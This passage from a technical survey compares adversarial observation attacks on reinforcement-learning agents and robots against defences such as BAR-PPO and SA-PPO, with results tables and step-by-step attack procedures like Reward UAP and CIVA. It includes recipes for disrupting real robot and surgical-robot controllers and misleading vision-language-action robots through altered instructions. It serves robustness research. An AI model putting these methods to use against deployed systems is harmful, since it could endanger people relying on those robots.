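These returns also give a rough idea of what MAD lacks. On Walker2d it did 4% of the damage that the strongest attack did, while Robust Sarsa did 83%. Knowing which actions lower the victim's return therefore closes most of the gap there, even without planning for later perturbations. On Ant, MAD did 43% and Robust Sarsa 50%, so about half of the damage required an attacker trained over whole episodes. The better objective can't be credited with all of that half, because SA-RL and PA-AD are trained against the victim,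 often with many training settings to choose from, whereas MAD takes a few gradient steps per frame.

Each row describes a single policy. Li and colleagues trained 17 victims per task and chose the median one by its returns without an attack and under the four attacks that need less computation. They ran SA-RL and PA-AD only on that victim because those attacks need more computation. The gaps between attacks differ on other victims. Sun and colleagues attacked another Walker2d policy with the same budget, and MAD cut its return by 36%, from 4,472 to 2,869, while PA-AD cut it by 82%. On their Hopper victim, PA-AD lowered the return to 160 and SA-RL lowered it to 636, the reverse of their order in the table.

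### Victims trained to resist attacks

Li and colleagues also attacked victims that had trained against perturbations chosen to lower their return.

| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 | 2,225 | 1,001 | 1,032 | 1,799 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 | 1,944 | 1,360 | 1,270 | 1,460 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 | 1,402 | 1,230 | 1,079 | 1,216 |
| Ant | 1,709 | 1,839 | 1,661 | 1,648 | 1,675 |

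The difference between the attacks nearly disappears on Ant, where none of them had a clear effect. It is still large on Hopper, where MAD did no damage and SA-RL halved the return.

The gap on Ant may be narrow because the defended policy learned to react so little to its observations that no perturbation within the budget produces a bad action. Its clean return is also a third of the undefended victim's, so an attack has less return to remove. But the undefended Ant fell to −3,107, so returns far below 1,648 were possible. Alternatively, the trained attackers may have failed to find the policy's weaknesses. The returns alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

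On Hopper, a likely explanation is that the attacks stop the robot without knocking it over. The task gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stands still for the whole episode scores about 1,000. The undefended Hopper scored 79 under SA-RL, with a spread of 2 between episodes, which suggests that it fell almost immediately and in much the same way each time.

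The critic attack raised the defended Hopper policy's return from 2,101 to 3,156. The policy was far from optimal, so an attack that pushes it away from its usual actions or follows a poor value estimate can improve its performance.

Other defences keep the clean return much higher. Li and colleagues compared four of them, including their own, BAR-PPO. The table gives the results for Walker2d, and its last column shows the lowest average return under any of the six attacks.

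| Defence | No attack | MAD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,662 | 4,507 | 336 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 2,531 | 2,316 | 426 |
| SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,833 | 997 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,226 | 4,373 | 1,064 |
| BAR-PPO | 4,732 | 4,750 | 2,699 |

Under the MAD attack, the undefended policy does better than two of the defended ones, and SA-PPO does best. Under the strongest attack, the undefended policy does worst, and BAR-PPO keeps more than twice as much return as any other policy.

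Results on the other three tasks are similar. MAD cut the return by less than 10% in 11 of the 16 combinations of task and defence, while the strongest attack cut it by at least a third in all of them. PA-AD was the strongest in eight cases, SA-RL in five and Robust Sarsa in three. One reason MAD does worse is that SA-PPO, WocaR-PPO and BAR-PPO all use the KL divergence between clean and perturbed actions during training. MAD maximises that same divergence, so these policies have already been trained for this kind of attack.

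A policy can look robust until someone invents a better attack. Sun and colleagues tested an SA-PPO policy on Ant that scored 4,662 under MAD and 2,511 under SA-RL, previously the strongest known attack. Under PA-AD it scored −1,296. The SA-PPO policy that Li and colleagues trained for Ant scored 2,355 under PA-AD, so a result for one policy is weak evidence about the defence in general.

### The 2021 comparison in MuJoCo

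Qiaoben and colleagues had run a similar comparison four years earlier, which included their two-stage attack.

| Task | Budget | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 1,869 | 2,808 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 902 | 1,299 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | 1,799 | 339 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | 1,648 | 413 | −493 | −841 |

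The attacks that plan over the whole episode mostly do more damage here too. The exception is Walker2d, where MAD did as much damage as SA-RL. The two-stage attack lowered the return there by another 900, so planning still helped, and neither MAD nor SA-RL had reached the limit of what an attacker could do.

The Walker2d budget was three times the one Sun and colleagues used. Both groups followed the 2021 setup of Zhang and colleagues, and their similar clean returns of 4,491 and 4,472 suggest that they attacked the same policy. If so, tripling the budget reduced the return under MAD from 2,869 to 902, but under SA-RL only from 1,086 to 880. The larger budget helped MAD, which doesn't plan, much more than SA-RL, probably because large errors in every frame make the robot fall even without coordination.

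### Atari and the lowest possible score

In some games, the per-frame attack already reduces the score to the lowest possible value. The table gives Qiaoben and colleagues' results for DQN victims, using the stronger optimiser for each attack. The per-frame column shows the better result from MAD and Huang's loss.

| Game | No attack | Per-frame | Critic attack | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
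| Pong | 20.5 | −21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 |
| Qbert | 9,402 | 210 | 158 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 80 | 96 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 189 | 134 | 7 |

In Pong, the per-frame attack already reached −21, the lowest possible score, so planning could not lower it further. In Qbert, the two-stage attack did better, but the per-frame attack had already removed 98% of the score, so either result would count as a complete failure of the victim. The difference matters more in Space Invaders, where the victim kept 16% of its score under the per-frame attack and none under the two-stage attack.

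Each of these averages comes from only five episodes. The zero in Space Invaders is still convincing because the victim scored nothing in any of the five. For some other victims, the difference is too small to show which attack is stronger. A PPO victim in Space Invaders, for example, averaged 172 under MAD and 166 under the two-stage attack, with spreads of more than 30.

The floor hides the gap only if the budget is large enough for the weaker attack to reach the floor. Sun and colleagues used far smaller budgets, such as 0.0002 in Pong, and averaged over 1,000 episodes. Their results for DQN victims include an attack that uses Huang's loss with momentum, which smooths the gradient over successive steps.

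| Game | No attack | Huang's loss, momentum | MAD | Victim's Q | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 52 | 95 | 88 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −14 | 15 | 14 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 15,823 | 36,074 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 2,337 | 5,718 | 6,468 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 775 | 869 | 938 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 26 | 130 | 88 | 0 |

Part of the gap between MAD and PA-AD here has nothing to do with dynamics. A DQN victim plays only its top action, and MAD can raise the KL divergence a lot without changing that action. Huang's loss targets the top action directly and did more damage than MAD in all seven games. The advantage of planning over this stronger per-frame attack ranges from almost nothing in Seaquest to a large difference in Boxing, where Huang's attack did 57% of PA-AD's damage.

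SA-RL, which searches the space of images poorly, did less damage than even the plain version of Huang's loss in all seven games and in all six tests against victims trained with A2C, another standard algorithm.

### Recovery and the length of the episode

How easily the victim recovers also seems to matter, although these experiments don't isolate it. A stumble only slows HalfCheetah down, but constant pushing adds up, and MAD did 79% of the strongest attack's damage on the undefended victim. Walker2d's episode ends if it falls, but at the smaller budget it apparently stays upright when the errors point in different directions from step to step. An attacker has to coordinate errors across several steps to make it fall, which MAD doesn't do.

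None of these comparisons varies only the episode length. Kakade and Langford's bound implies that the effect of later perturbations can grow with the horizon. Two versions of Venkatesh and colleagues' map of gold and bombs roughly illustrate this. When an episode could last 100 steps, trained attackers reduced an undefended agent's average return from 4 to −18. When it could last 1,000 steps, they reduced it from 7 to −612, largely by trapping the agent in loops. The two versions also differ in other ways, and these results measure the possible damage, not the advantage over a per-frame attack.

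### How a test can overstate robustness

Apart from sampling error, each return in these tables is an upper limit on what the victim would earn under the strongest possible attack, and a new attack may lower that limit. The most recent of these studies, from November 2026, therefore trained new attackers against agents whose weights were already fixed.

Venkatesh and colleagues studied a defence in which the agent keeps a set of all the true positions consistent with its past observations and actions, and chooses the action whose worst value over that set is highest. On the version of the map with 100-step episodes, a ten-step per-frame attack showed almost no difference in robustness between this agent, which earned a return of 4.02, and an undefended agent, which earned 4.06. A third agent, which had trained under attack but then chose its actions in the ordinary way, also earned 4.06.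 When attackers were trained separately against each agent, the defended agent earned 1.34, the undefended agent −18.12 and the third agent −14.06.

Even a trained attacker can miss a weakness if it lacks information that the defender uses. On the version with 1,000-step episodes, the researchers tested two variants of the defence, which differed in how the agent had learned its Q-function. Against attackers that had access only to the agent's true position, the variants had average returns of −159 and −352, compared with −612 for the undefended agent. When the researchers trained attackers that could also observe the agent's set of possible positions, the averages fell to −435 and −611, so the second variant no longer had an advantage in average return over the undefended agent. It kept a smaller advantage in the worst result across all attackers, −848 against −969.

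That worst case also includes the return without an attack, because the first variant earned −687 when nobody attacked it, less than it earned under the attackers trained against it. Its set of possible positions usually contained three or four squares, some of them close to a bomb, and the agent was so cautious that it ran out of time in about 70% of its episodes.

A trained attacker can also fail to learn anything. In the pole-balancing task, the attacker gets useful feedback only when the pole falls, and it never made the pole fall during training against four of the five defended agents. Those four agents later got perfect scores in testing, as agents with no weakness would, so Venkatesh and colleagues did not count these results as evidence of robustness. They trained another attacker with a reward for tilting the pole and moving the cart off centre, which provides feedback earlier.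 It still never ended an episode against two of the five agents.

### Training against the strongest attacker

A developer who wants to know the worst case should test with the strongest attack available, but shouldn't necessarily train the victim against it. When not under attack, the victims that Li and colleagues trained adversarially earned 32% to 72% less return than ordinary PPO.

Their explanation is that a very strong attacker can block the route from a poor policy to a good one. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the attacker can show the victim either state. Always taking the second action has an average value of −0.65, and always taking the first has a value of 1.03. Neither policy depends on what it observes, so the attacker can't harm either one.

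Ordinary training can get from the worse policy to the better one through an intermediate policy that takes the first action only in the second state and has a value of about 0.2. But an attacker who swaps the two observations makes that intermediate policy do the opposite in each state, which lowers its value to −2.09, the lowest possible. If the victim instead changes its behaviour in both states together, its value falls to about −0.94 before it rises. Gradient training against the strongest attacker therefore gets stuck at −0.65. In a simple example of this kind, training from about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor policy.

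Li and colleagues propose training instead against a per-frame attacker that maximises the KL divergence, as MAD does. The table compares the two kinds of training, and its "worst" columns show the lowest average return under any of the six attacks. Unlike BAR-PPO, these victims had no additional training on clean observations.

| Task | Return-based attacker: clean | Worst | Per-frame attacker: clean | Worst |
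|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,675 | 1,037 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,287 | 3,473 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 | 1,079 | 3,619 | 3,337 |
| Ant | 1,709 | 1,648 | 3,647 | 2,659 |

An attack that performs poorly as a test can still be useful in training. Training against the per-frame attacker gave a higher clean return on all four tasks and a much higher worst-case return on three.

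These experiments don't show whether a trajectory-aware attacker spoils training, because the return-based attacker was not trajectory-aware. It took states and estimated advantages from clean rollouts and used PGD to make good actions less likely and bad ones more likely. In practice, this is a value-weighted attack that ignores later perturbations. It is also noisy, because it uses only one sampled action per state.

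Sun and colleagues trained victims against a trajectory-aware attacker, PA-AD, by alternating between training the victim and training the attacker. On Ant, the resulting policy scored 5,469 without an attack, close to an undefended policy's 5,687, and 2,986 under PA-AD. A policy trained the same way against SA-RL scored only 220 under PA-AD. Alternation may help because the attacker always lags a little behind the victim, so the victim never faces quite the strongest attacker.

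Another way to moderate the attacker is to adjust its strength from state to state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker destroys the agent's observations on the bridge, the agent never gets across and has no reward to learn from. On open ground, the same attack would do little harm. The method therefore limits the attack so that an agent that adapts to it can still earn the worst-case return plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and clean returns. With a clean return of 100, a worst case of 0 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent can still earn 60.

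The experiments used HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting and a gradient attack guided by the victim's critic. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength resisted attacks of that strength, but not attacks that were much weaker or much stronger. Training with random strengths gave broader protection, and training with the adaptive attack at $\alpha = 0.6$ worked better still, both with and without an attack at test time. The main tests used the same kind of attack as the training, so they don't show how well these agents would resist SA-RL or PA-AD.

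## How many rollouts the attacker needs

The strongest attackers in these comparisons usually trained for millions of steps in a simulator. Someone attacking a real robot may only be able to record a few runs, and estimates of the disturbed quantities from so little data may be too noisy to help. In 2022, Ying and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker can do with as few as five rollouts, using universal perturbations against robots that navigate by camera.

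### Reward UAP and Trajectory UAP

Their main attack, Reward UAP (for "universal adversarial perturbation"), follows the disturbed policy gradient:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$.
2. Add the current $\delta$ to every frame and record a few rollouts.
3. At each recorded step, compute $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t + \delta)$, the change in $\delta$ that would make the chosen action more likely.
4. Multiply it by an estimate of the action's value, $\hat{R}_t$, and add up the results.
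5. Move $\delta$ a small distance in the opposite direction, and return to step 2.

After the last update, the attacker rescales $\delta$ to use the whole budget.

The attacker collects rollouts from the victim under the current perturbation, so after the first update they contain the states that the attacked policy visits. These states don't exactly match those visited under the final perturbation. If $\delta$ is still small when the updates end, rescaling makes it much stronger than any perturbation the attacker has tried in a rollout.

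Ying and colleagues give two options for $\hat{R}_t$. One is the discounted return after the action in the recorded rollout, which equals the disturbed Q-value on average. The other is the victim's own Q-function, which estimates the return if the attack stops after the current step.

Trajectory UAP is for an attacker who can see only whether the robot arrives. It replaces the task's rewards with a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If the robot arrives at step $T$, the estimated value of the action at step $t$ is

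$$\hat{R}_t = \gamma^{T-t}$$

and if the robot never arrives, the estimate is 0 for every action. This is still a sampled return and not the exact disturbed Q-value, because the same action might lead to success in one run and failure in another.

Trajectory UAP's weights also differ slightly from the exact gradient because they omit a factor of $\gamma^t$ that comes from the discounted state distribution. With that factor, every action in a successful run would have the same weight, $\gamma^T$. Without it, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, an action taken 100 steps before arrival counts only 0.37 times as much as the last one.

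A rollout in which the victim fails has a weight of zero at every step, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The attacker therefore learns only from rollouts in which the victim succeeds, and these become rarer as the attack improves. Once the victim's success rate falls to 5%, only one rollout in 20 is useful. If the victim fails in every rollout from the start, $\delta$ stays at zero.

The attacker could fix part of this by subtracting the average success rate from each run's result. This works for the same reason as replacing Q-values with advantages, and *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a well-chosen baseline can greatly reduce the noise. If the victim succeeds in 93% of its runs, each success would get a weight of 0.07 and each failure −0.93, ignoring the discount. The attacker would then learn mostly from the few failed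 runs, which Trajectory UAP ignores. If successes and failures have gradients of similar size, subtracting the average reduces the variance about 14-fold. It helps much less when the victim rarely succeeds.

### The Habitat experiments

The victims were publicly released PointGoal navigators trained with PPO. Some received colour images and others depth images, which record the distance to each visible point. Ying and colleagues tested them on three sets of indoor scenes: Habitat-test (100 episodes), Gibson (994 episodes) and Matterport3D (MP3D, 495 episodes). Episodes lasted up to 500 actions. The budget limited the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm, and the root-mean-square change per input was 0.5 for colour and 0.03 for depth.

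Each attack had five rollouts. The naive attack used clean rollouts and made the victim's preferred action less likely on average. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

| Scenes and input | No attack | Naive | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat-test, colour | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Gibson, colour | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
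| MP3D, colour | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Habitat-test, depth | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gibson, depth | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| MP3D, depth | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The new attacks have a large advantage only on Gibson with depth images, where the victim's success rate was 0.44 under the naive attack and 0.05 under Trajectory UAP. On Habitat-test with depth images, all three attacks did equally well. On MP3D with colour images, the naive attack was marginally the best. In three of the six tests, the naive attack had already cut the success rate to 0.05 or less, so no other attack could do much better.

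Reward UAP does better when judged by average reward, which it is designed to lower. It left the victim with less reward than the naive attack did in five of the six tests. On MP3D with colour images, the reward was −2.54 under Reward UAP and 0.24 under the naive attack, although the victim almost never reached the goal under either. Habitat's reward depends on the distance to the goal, so Reward UAP probably led the robot further away. In the sixth test, Habitat-test with colour images, Reward UAP did worse than the naive attack on both measures.

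Ying and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that their methods reduce performance significantly more than the naive attack on all the measures they used. Trajectory UAP beat both other attacks on every measure only with depth images, although the researchers write that it beat them in almost all the Gibson and MP3D tests.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. With 100 test episodes, a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. The choice of training rollouts adds more uncertainty, because a different set of five would have produced a different perturbation. Ying and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated attacks, so even the large gap on Gibson could be partly due to a lucky choice of rollouts.

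They then gave the attacks more data on Habitat-test with depth images, where the three had tied.

| Training rollouts | Naive | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

With 15 rollouts, Reward UAP cut the success rate to 0.16, while the naive attack did no better than before. Those rollouts contain at most 7,500 actions, whereas Sun and colleagues used 5 million steps to train SA-RL on Ant. The attacker needs so little data partly because it can compute the gradient through the victim's network and has to find only one perturbation.

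Trajectory UAP hardly improved. This may be partly because about half of its new data contributed nothing, since about half the runs fail at this level of success.

Ying and colleagues attribute Reward UAP's improvement to a more accurate gradient. But the attacker with 15 rollouts may also have made more updates, because the total number of rollouts is the number of updates times the rollouts per update. They also don't state which option for $\hat{R}_t$ produced these results. They probably used the sampled return, since PPO victims have no Q-function. If they used the victim's own values, the improvement would be evidence for using disturbed states but not for using the disturbed Q-function.

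### Bias and variance

The ablation fits the standard statistical trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains in an estimate however much data goes into it, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next. *Loaded DiCE* (2019), a paper on estimating gradients in reinforcement learning, describes sampled returns as unbiased but high in variance, and learned value functions as biased but low in variance.

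Sampled returns vary so much because each one depends on chance events throughout the rest of the run. If a robot takes a good turn and gets stuck behind a sofa 200 steps later, the good turn gets a low return. Such accidents average out over many rollouts. The victim's Q-function already reflects an average over many runs, but none of those runs included an attack.

As an invented example, suppose that a shortcut, such as using the victim's Q-function on clean rollouts, always gives a slope that is wrong by 1. A single disturbed rollout gives an unbiased estimate of the slope with a typical error of 3. Averaging $n$ disturbed rollouts reduces that error to $3/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.34 for five rollouts and 0.77 for 15. Averaging is therefore more accurate than the shortcut only with more than nine rollouts.

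The naive attack has little variance because it uses no returns and each clean rollout supplies hundreds of frames. Its results were almost the same with 5, 10 and 15 rollouts, which suggests that it was already close to the best perturbation for its objective. More clean frames would make the estimate of that objective more precise, but the objective is the wrong average to optimize.

The choice of states involves a similar trade-off. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) examines agents that learn from data recorded under a different policy. The correct weighting of states is hard to estimate, and algorithms that use the incorrect weighting taken directly from the recorded data often perform well anyway. The paper suggests that this is partly because the weighting doesn't always change the solution. The weighting is more likely to matter for a universal perturbation,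 because a single $\delta$ has to work in every state.

As a compromise, an attacker can also add up the rewards from the next $k$ steps of a disturbed rollout and use the victim's value function for everything after that. This amounts to assuming that the attack stops after $k$ steps, so a larger $k$ means less bias and more variance.

### When rollouts are plentiful

With enough data, researchers can measure how much the disturbed rollouts themselves add. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacked victims that controlled simulated MuJoCo bodies from camera images. The attacker had no access to the victim's weights, and trained one network to produce perturbations and a critic to estimate the victim's return under them. In a separate test, the critic was trained without perturbations.

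The attack did modestly less damage on all five tasks when its critic learned from clean data instead of disturbed data. The largest difference was on a walking task, where the victim's return was 944 without an attack, 36 under the full attack and 118 when the critic had learned from clean data. Even the weaker version removed 87% of the return.

Huang, Jin and colleagues also cut the number of real environment steps the attacker needed from 800,000 to 160,000, with about the same damage, by using simulated rollouts from a learned model of the environment. The attacker still queried the victim 800,000 times. Their versions of PA-AD and SA-RL used 4 million real steps.

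Without a learned model or the victim's gradients, an attacker may need many rollouts. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a small patterned ball that disrupts a robot arm when the cameras can see it. In each iteration, they ran the robot once with a random pattern added to the ball's texture and once with the same pattern subtracted, then moved the texture in the direction that gave the better loss. The texture consists of 49,152 numbers, so the gradient estimate from one pair of runs typically has a cosine of only about 0.0045 with the true gradient. They ran 500 iterations, or 1,000 disturbed rollouts, for each combination of robot model and task, and the optimisation took about a week on one graphics card. The ball reduced average success by 31% to 40%.

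Disturbed rollouts can also be useful without any estimate of returns. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attack a robot's written instructions instead of its images, for example by misspelling a word, to make the robot complete a different task from the one instructed. They run the robot with each promising wording, record what it sees, and compute what the same model would do in those situations if given the attacker's task. They then favour wordings that bring the robot's actions closer to the computed ones.

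The method still uses disturbed states, but it compares actions directly instead of relying on the noisy returns. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine robot models. Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that a fixed set of recorded images would be the wrong data for this search, because each new wording changes what the robot sees later. The same argument applies to image perturbations, though success with altered text is only indirect evidence about them.

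### Attacks computed from clean recordings

Some attackers do a lot of damage without recording the victim under attack. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) computed universal perturbations for Atari victims from one clean episode. They kept only the frames where the victim's choice seemed to matter most, judging by how much its Q-values differed between actions, and looked for a perturbation that changed the victim's top action in 95% of those frames.

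At a budget of 0.01, the strongest version of the universal-perturbation attack cut a DQN victim's score in Pong from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, and in Freeway from 34 to 2.1. FGSM cut the scores to −21 and 0. Preparing the universal perturbation for Pong took about 36 seconds. Adding it to a frame then took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with about 1.3 milliseconds per frame for FGSM.

Schott and colleagues describe a related attack, CopyCAT, which prepares one perturbation for each action the attacker might want the victim to take. An attacker with a target policy can then pick one of these at each step without further computation on the victim's network.

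Clean recordings probably work well in Atari because the attack doesn't lead the victim into states very different from the recorded ones. Tekgul and Marchal note that episodes of the same game differ little from one another. When a Pong player misses the ball, for example, the next rally looks much like the last one.

The attack was weaker on the MuJoCo tasks Walker2d and Humanoid, where it needed a budget of about 0.2, four times what Li and colleagues used for Walker2d. But these tests are weak evidence about clean recordings, because the attack minimised the value of the false observation, which is the wrong target.

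In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked robot-arm policies trained to copy human demonstrations. This setting has no reward function, and they used no simulator for the attack. They searched for a single perturbation, within a budget of 0.0625, that maximized the victim's error on the recorded demonstrations.

On the two harder tasks, moving a can into a bin and fitting a nut over a rod, success under attack was 5% or less for all five types of policy. One type, IBC, almost never succeeded at these tasks even without an attack. Lifting a cube leaves more room for error, and the results varied more. The simplest policy's success rate fell from 97% to 7%, while that of Diffusion Policy, which forms its actions by gradually removing random noise, fell from 100% to 47%. IBC's success rate fell only from 76% to 69%.

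These policies may be easy targets because they have learned only from successful demonstrations. A small error can take the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, and the victim may then fail even if the attacker does nothing more. Kalra and colleagues didn't test a trajectory-aware attack, but one could hardly have done more damage on the two harder tasks.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a fixed perturbation less effective in physical trials. The trials used a surgical robot on artificial tissue, with two tasks and three types of policy. In attacks meant only to disrupt the robot, rather than steer it in a chosen direction, PGD, computed afresh for each image, prevented success in every trial. A fixed perturbation computed from the training recordings left success rates between 0 and 60%, compared with 50% to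 90% without an attack. Each combination had only ten trials.

Jin and colleagues suggest that a fixed perturbation can't adapt to images it wasn't designed for. For their third attack, they trained a network on the same clean recordings to produce a new perturbation for each image, and the disruptive version of this attack also reduced success to zero. This suggests that the main limitation was the fixed perturbation more than the clean recordings, although the third attack had a looser limit that allowed visible changes in brightness and contrast.

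### An attack built from safe demonstrations

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, assume an attacker who has neither the victim's weights nor any chance to query it before the attack. All it has from the victim is 20 recordings of normal, safe operation. It also needs its own copy of the environment, including the task reward. The attack works as follows:

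1. Train a substitute policy in the attacker's copy of the environment, alternating with a network that learns to distinguish the states it visits from those in the safe recordings. The attacker treats a state unlike the recordings as a sign of danger.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to the recordings.
3. At each step of the attack, use PGD to find a false observation that would make the substitute take an action leading to a dangerous-looking next state. Show the same observation to the victim.

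The attacker looks only one step ahead and ignores later perturbations. At the largest budgets, the attack still raised the average safety cost per episode from 1.1 to 125 in a task where a car drives in circles, and from 0.1 to 257 in one where it drives along a corridor. It caused more cost than random perturbations in 12 of 15 task-budget combinations, and in seven of those it also beat attacks that used the victim's own critics. The attack worked about as well with recordings of a different safe policy for the same task.

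Fan and colleagues also tried the attack on a small robot car on an indoor track. It drove the car off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random perturbations never did. Attacks that only maximised the change in the substitute's actions succeeded in 10 of 25 runs. When the attacker could use the victim's gradients instead of the substitute's, both the demonstration-based attack and a per-frame attack drove the car off the track in all five runs. In this small test, the choice of objective made a visible difference only when the attacker lacked access to the victim's network.

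## Victims with memory and image inputs

Many recent agents don't choose actions from the current observation alone. They keep an internal state $z_t$, a list of numbers that a recurrent network updates at each step from its previous value, the last action and the new observation:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, h(s_t)), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_t)$$

A robot with such a memory can return to a door that it passed a minute ago and can no longer see.

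The theory still applies if the attacker treats the pair $(s, z)$ as the state. That pair has its own dynamics, disturbed state distribution and disturbed Q-function. But memory adds a second way for a false frame to do harm, because a perturbation that leaves the current action unchanged still changes $z$, which may change an action many steps later. An attack optimized only for its effect on the current action misses this. Computing the exact gradient for a universal perturbation also requires backpropagating through every frame that contributed to $z_t$.

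### Dilution and accumulation

Suppose an agent's memory is a running average of what it observes, $m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,o_t$. Shifting one observation by 1 shifts the memory by 0.1, and ten steps later that shift has decayed to 0.035. Shifting every observation by 1 in the same direction eventually shifts the memory by 1. If the sign of each shift is random instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the memory typically moves by about 0.23.

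An attack that computes each perturbation without regard to the previous one can therefore waste much of its budget. But unlike a running average, many real recurrent networks can store a single observation for a long time, so one well-chosen false frame may also do lasting harm.

Memory can help the victim too. Russo and Proutiere pointed out in 2019 that an attack makes the victim's task partially observable, because different true states can produce the same false observation. Earlier observations then help tell those states apart. The two researchers compared ordinary DQN victims with DRQN ones, which have a recurrent layer. On MountainCar, their trained attacker cut the return by an average of 28.5% for DQN and 16.8% for DRQN. A gradient attack cut it by 14.5% for DQN and 8.2% for DRQN. The gap was smaller on Cartpole, where the trained attacker cut the return by an average of 16.8%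 for DQN and 14.5% for DRQN.

This evidence is thin because it comes from only one DRQN policy per task. The DQN average on MountainCar also includes the victim that the attacker had trained against. Without that victim, the average loss was about 18%, hardly more than the DRQN victim's. The paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker had also trained against the DRQN victim. If it hadn't, memory may explain little of the gap. The gradient attack needs no training, so its results don't have this problem. The trained attacker also chose its perturbations from the true state alone, and it might have done more damage with access to the victim's memory.

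### CIVA

The August 2026 study *CIVA* compares six attacks on agents with memory. The victims are DreamerV3 agents, which learn a model of their environment and train their policy on experience simulated in that model. Each agent feeds 64-by-64 colour images into a recurrent internal state, which the actor and critic networks both take as input.

The researchers argue that this internal state dilutes perturbations that vary from frame to frame. Their attack, also called CIVA, therefore draws every perturbation from a small set of shared directions. It finds them in advance:

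1. Run the victim without an attack, and wait 200 steps for its internal state to settle.
2. For each of 600 frames, use eight PGD steps to find a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate.
3. Stack the 600 perturbations, each 12,288 numbers long, into a matrix. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the matrix's content, and keep the top 32.

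These 32 directions accounted for over 95% of the perturbations' total squared size on every task. During the attack, each perturbation is a mixture $\delta_t = V\alpha_t$, where the columns of $V$ are the 32 directions. The attacker starts from the previous frame's coefficients and takes eight gradient steps to find new ones, $\alpha^*_t$, that lower the critic's estimate. A moving average then smooths the result:

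$$\alpha_t = 0.75\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.25\,\alpha^*_t$$

The tests used a simulated two-legged walker, Pong, and Crafter, a survival game that rewards achievements. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 24 brightness levels. The table shows how much of the return each attack removed and the average KL divergence between the victim's clean and attacked action probabilities.

| Attack | Walker: loss | KL | Pong: loss | KL | Crafter: loss | KL |
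|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 1.84% | 0.753 | 66.67% | 0.155 | 19.80% | 1.837 |
| Universal perturbation | 23.25% | 1.000 | 14.29% | 0.098 | 29.70% | 0.310 |
| PA-AD | 17.38% | 1.350 | 19.05% | 0.069 | 19.80% | 0.913 |
| "Illusory" | 16.50% | 1.018 | 23.81% | 0.138 | 19.80% | 1.562 |
| DAPGD | 18.79% | 0.775 | 9.52% | 0.080 | 9.90% | 1.960 |
| CIVA | 26.07% | 1.130 | 85.71% | 0.184 | 29.70% | 0.326 |

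CIVA did the most damage on the walker and in Pong, and tied with the universal perturbation in Crafter. The damage was still moderate in absolute terms. The Pong score fell from 21 to 3, whereas attacks with much smaller budgets had driven victims without memory to −21. The percentages cover the whole 1,000-step episode, although the attacks began only at step 200. If the walker earns reward at a steady rate, CIVA removed about a third of what the walker would have earned after the attack began.

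The KL columns are evidence against the per-frame view. PA-AD changed the walker's actions most but ranked fourth in damage. MAD and DAPGD changed them by nearly the same amount, but DAPGD did ten times as much damage. In Crafter, DAPGD changed the actions most and did the least damage, while the two most damaging attacks changed them least.

### What made CIVA work

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the attack on the walker. The last column shows the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next.

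| Version | Loss | KL | Change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 26.07% | 1.130 | 0.646 |
| No smoothing | 26.84% | 0.798 | 1.750 |
| Critic attack on all pixels | 12.61% | 0.730 | 3.235 |
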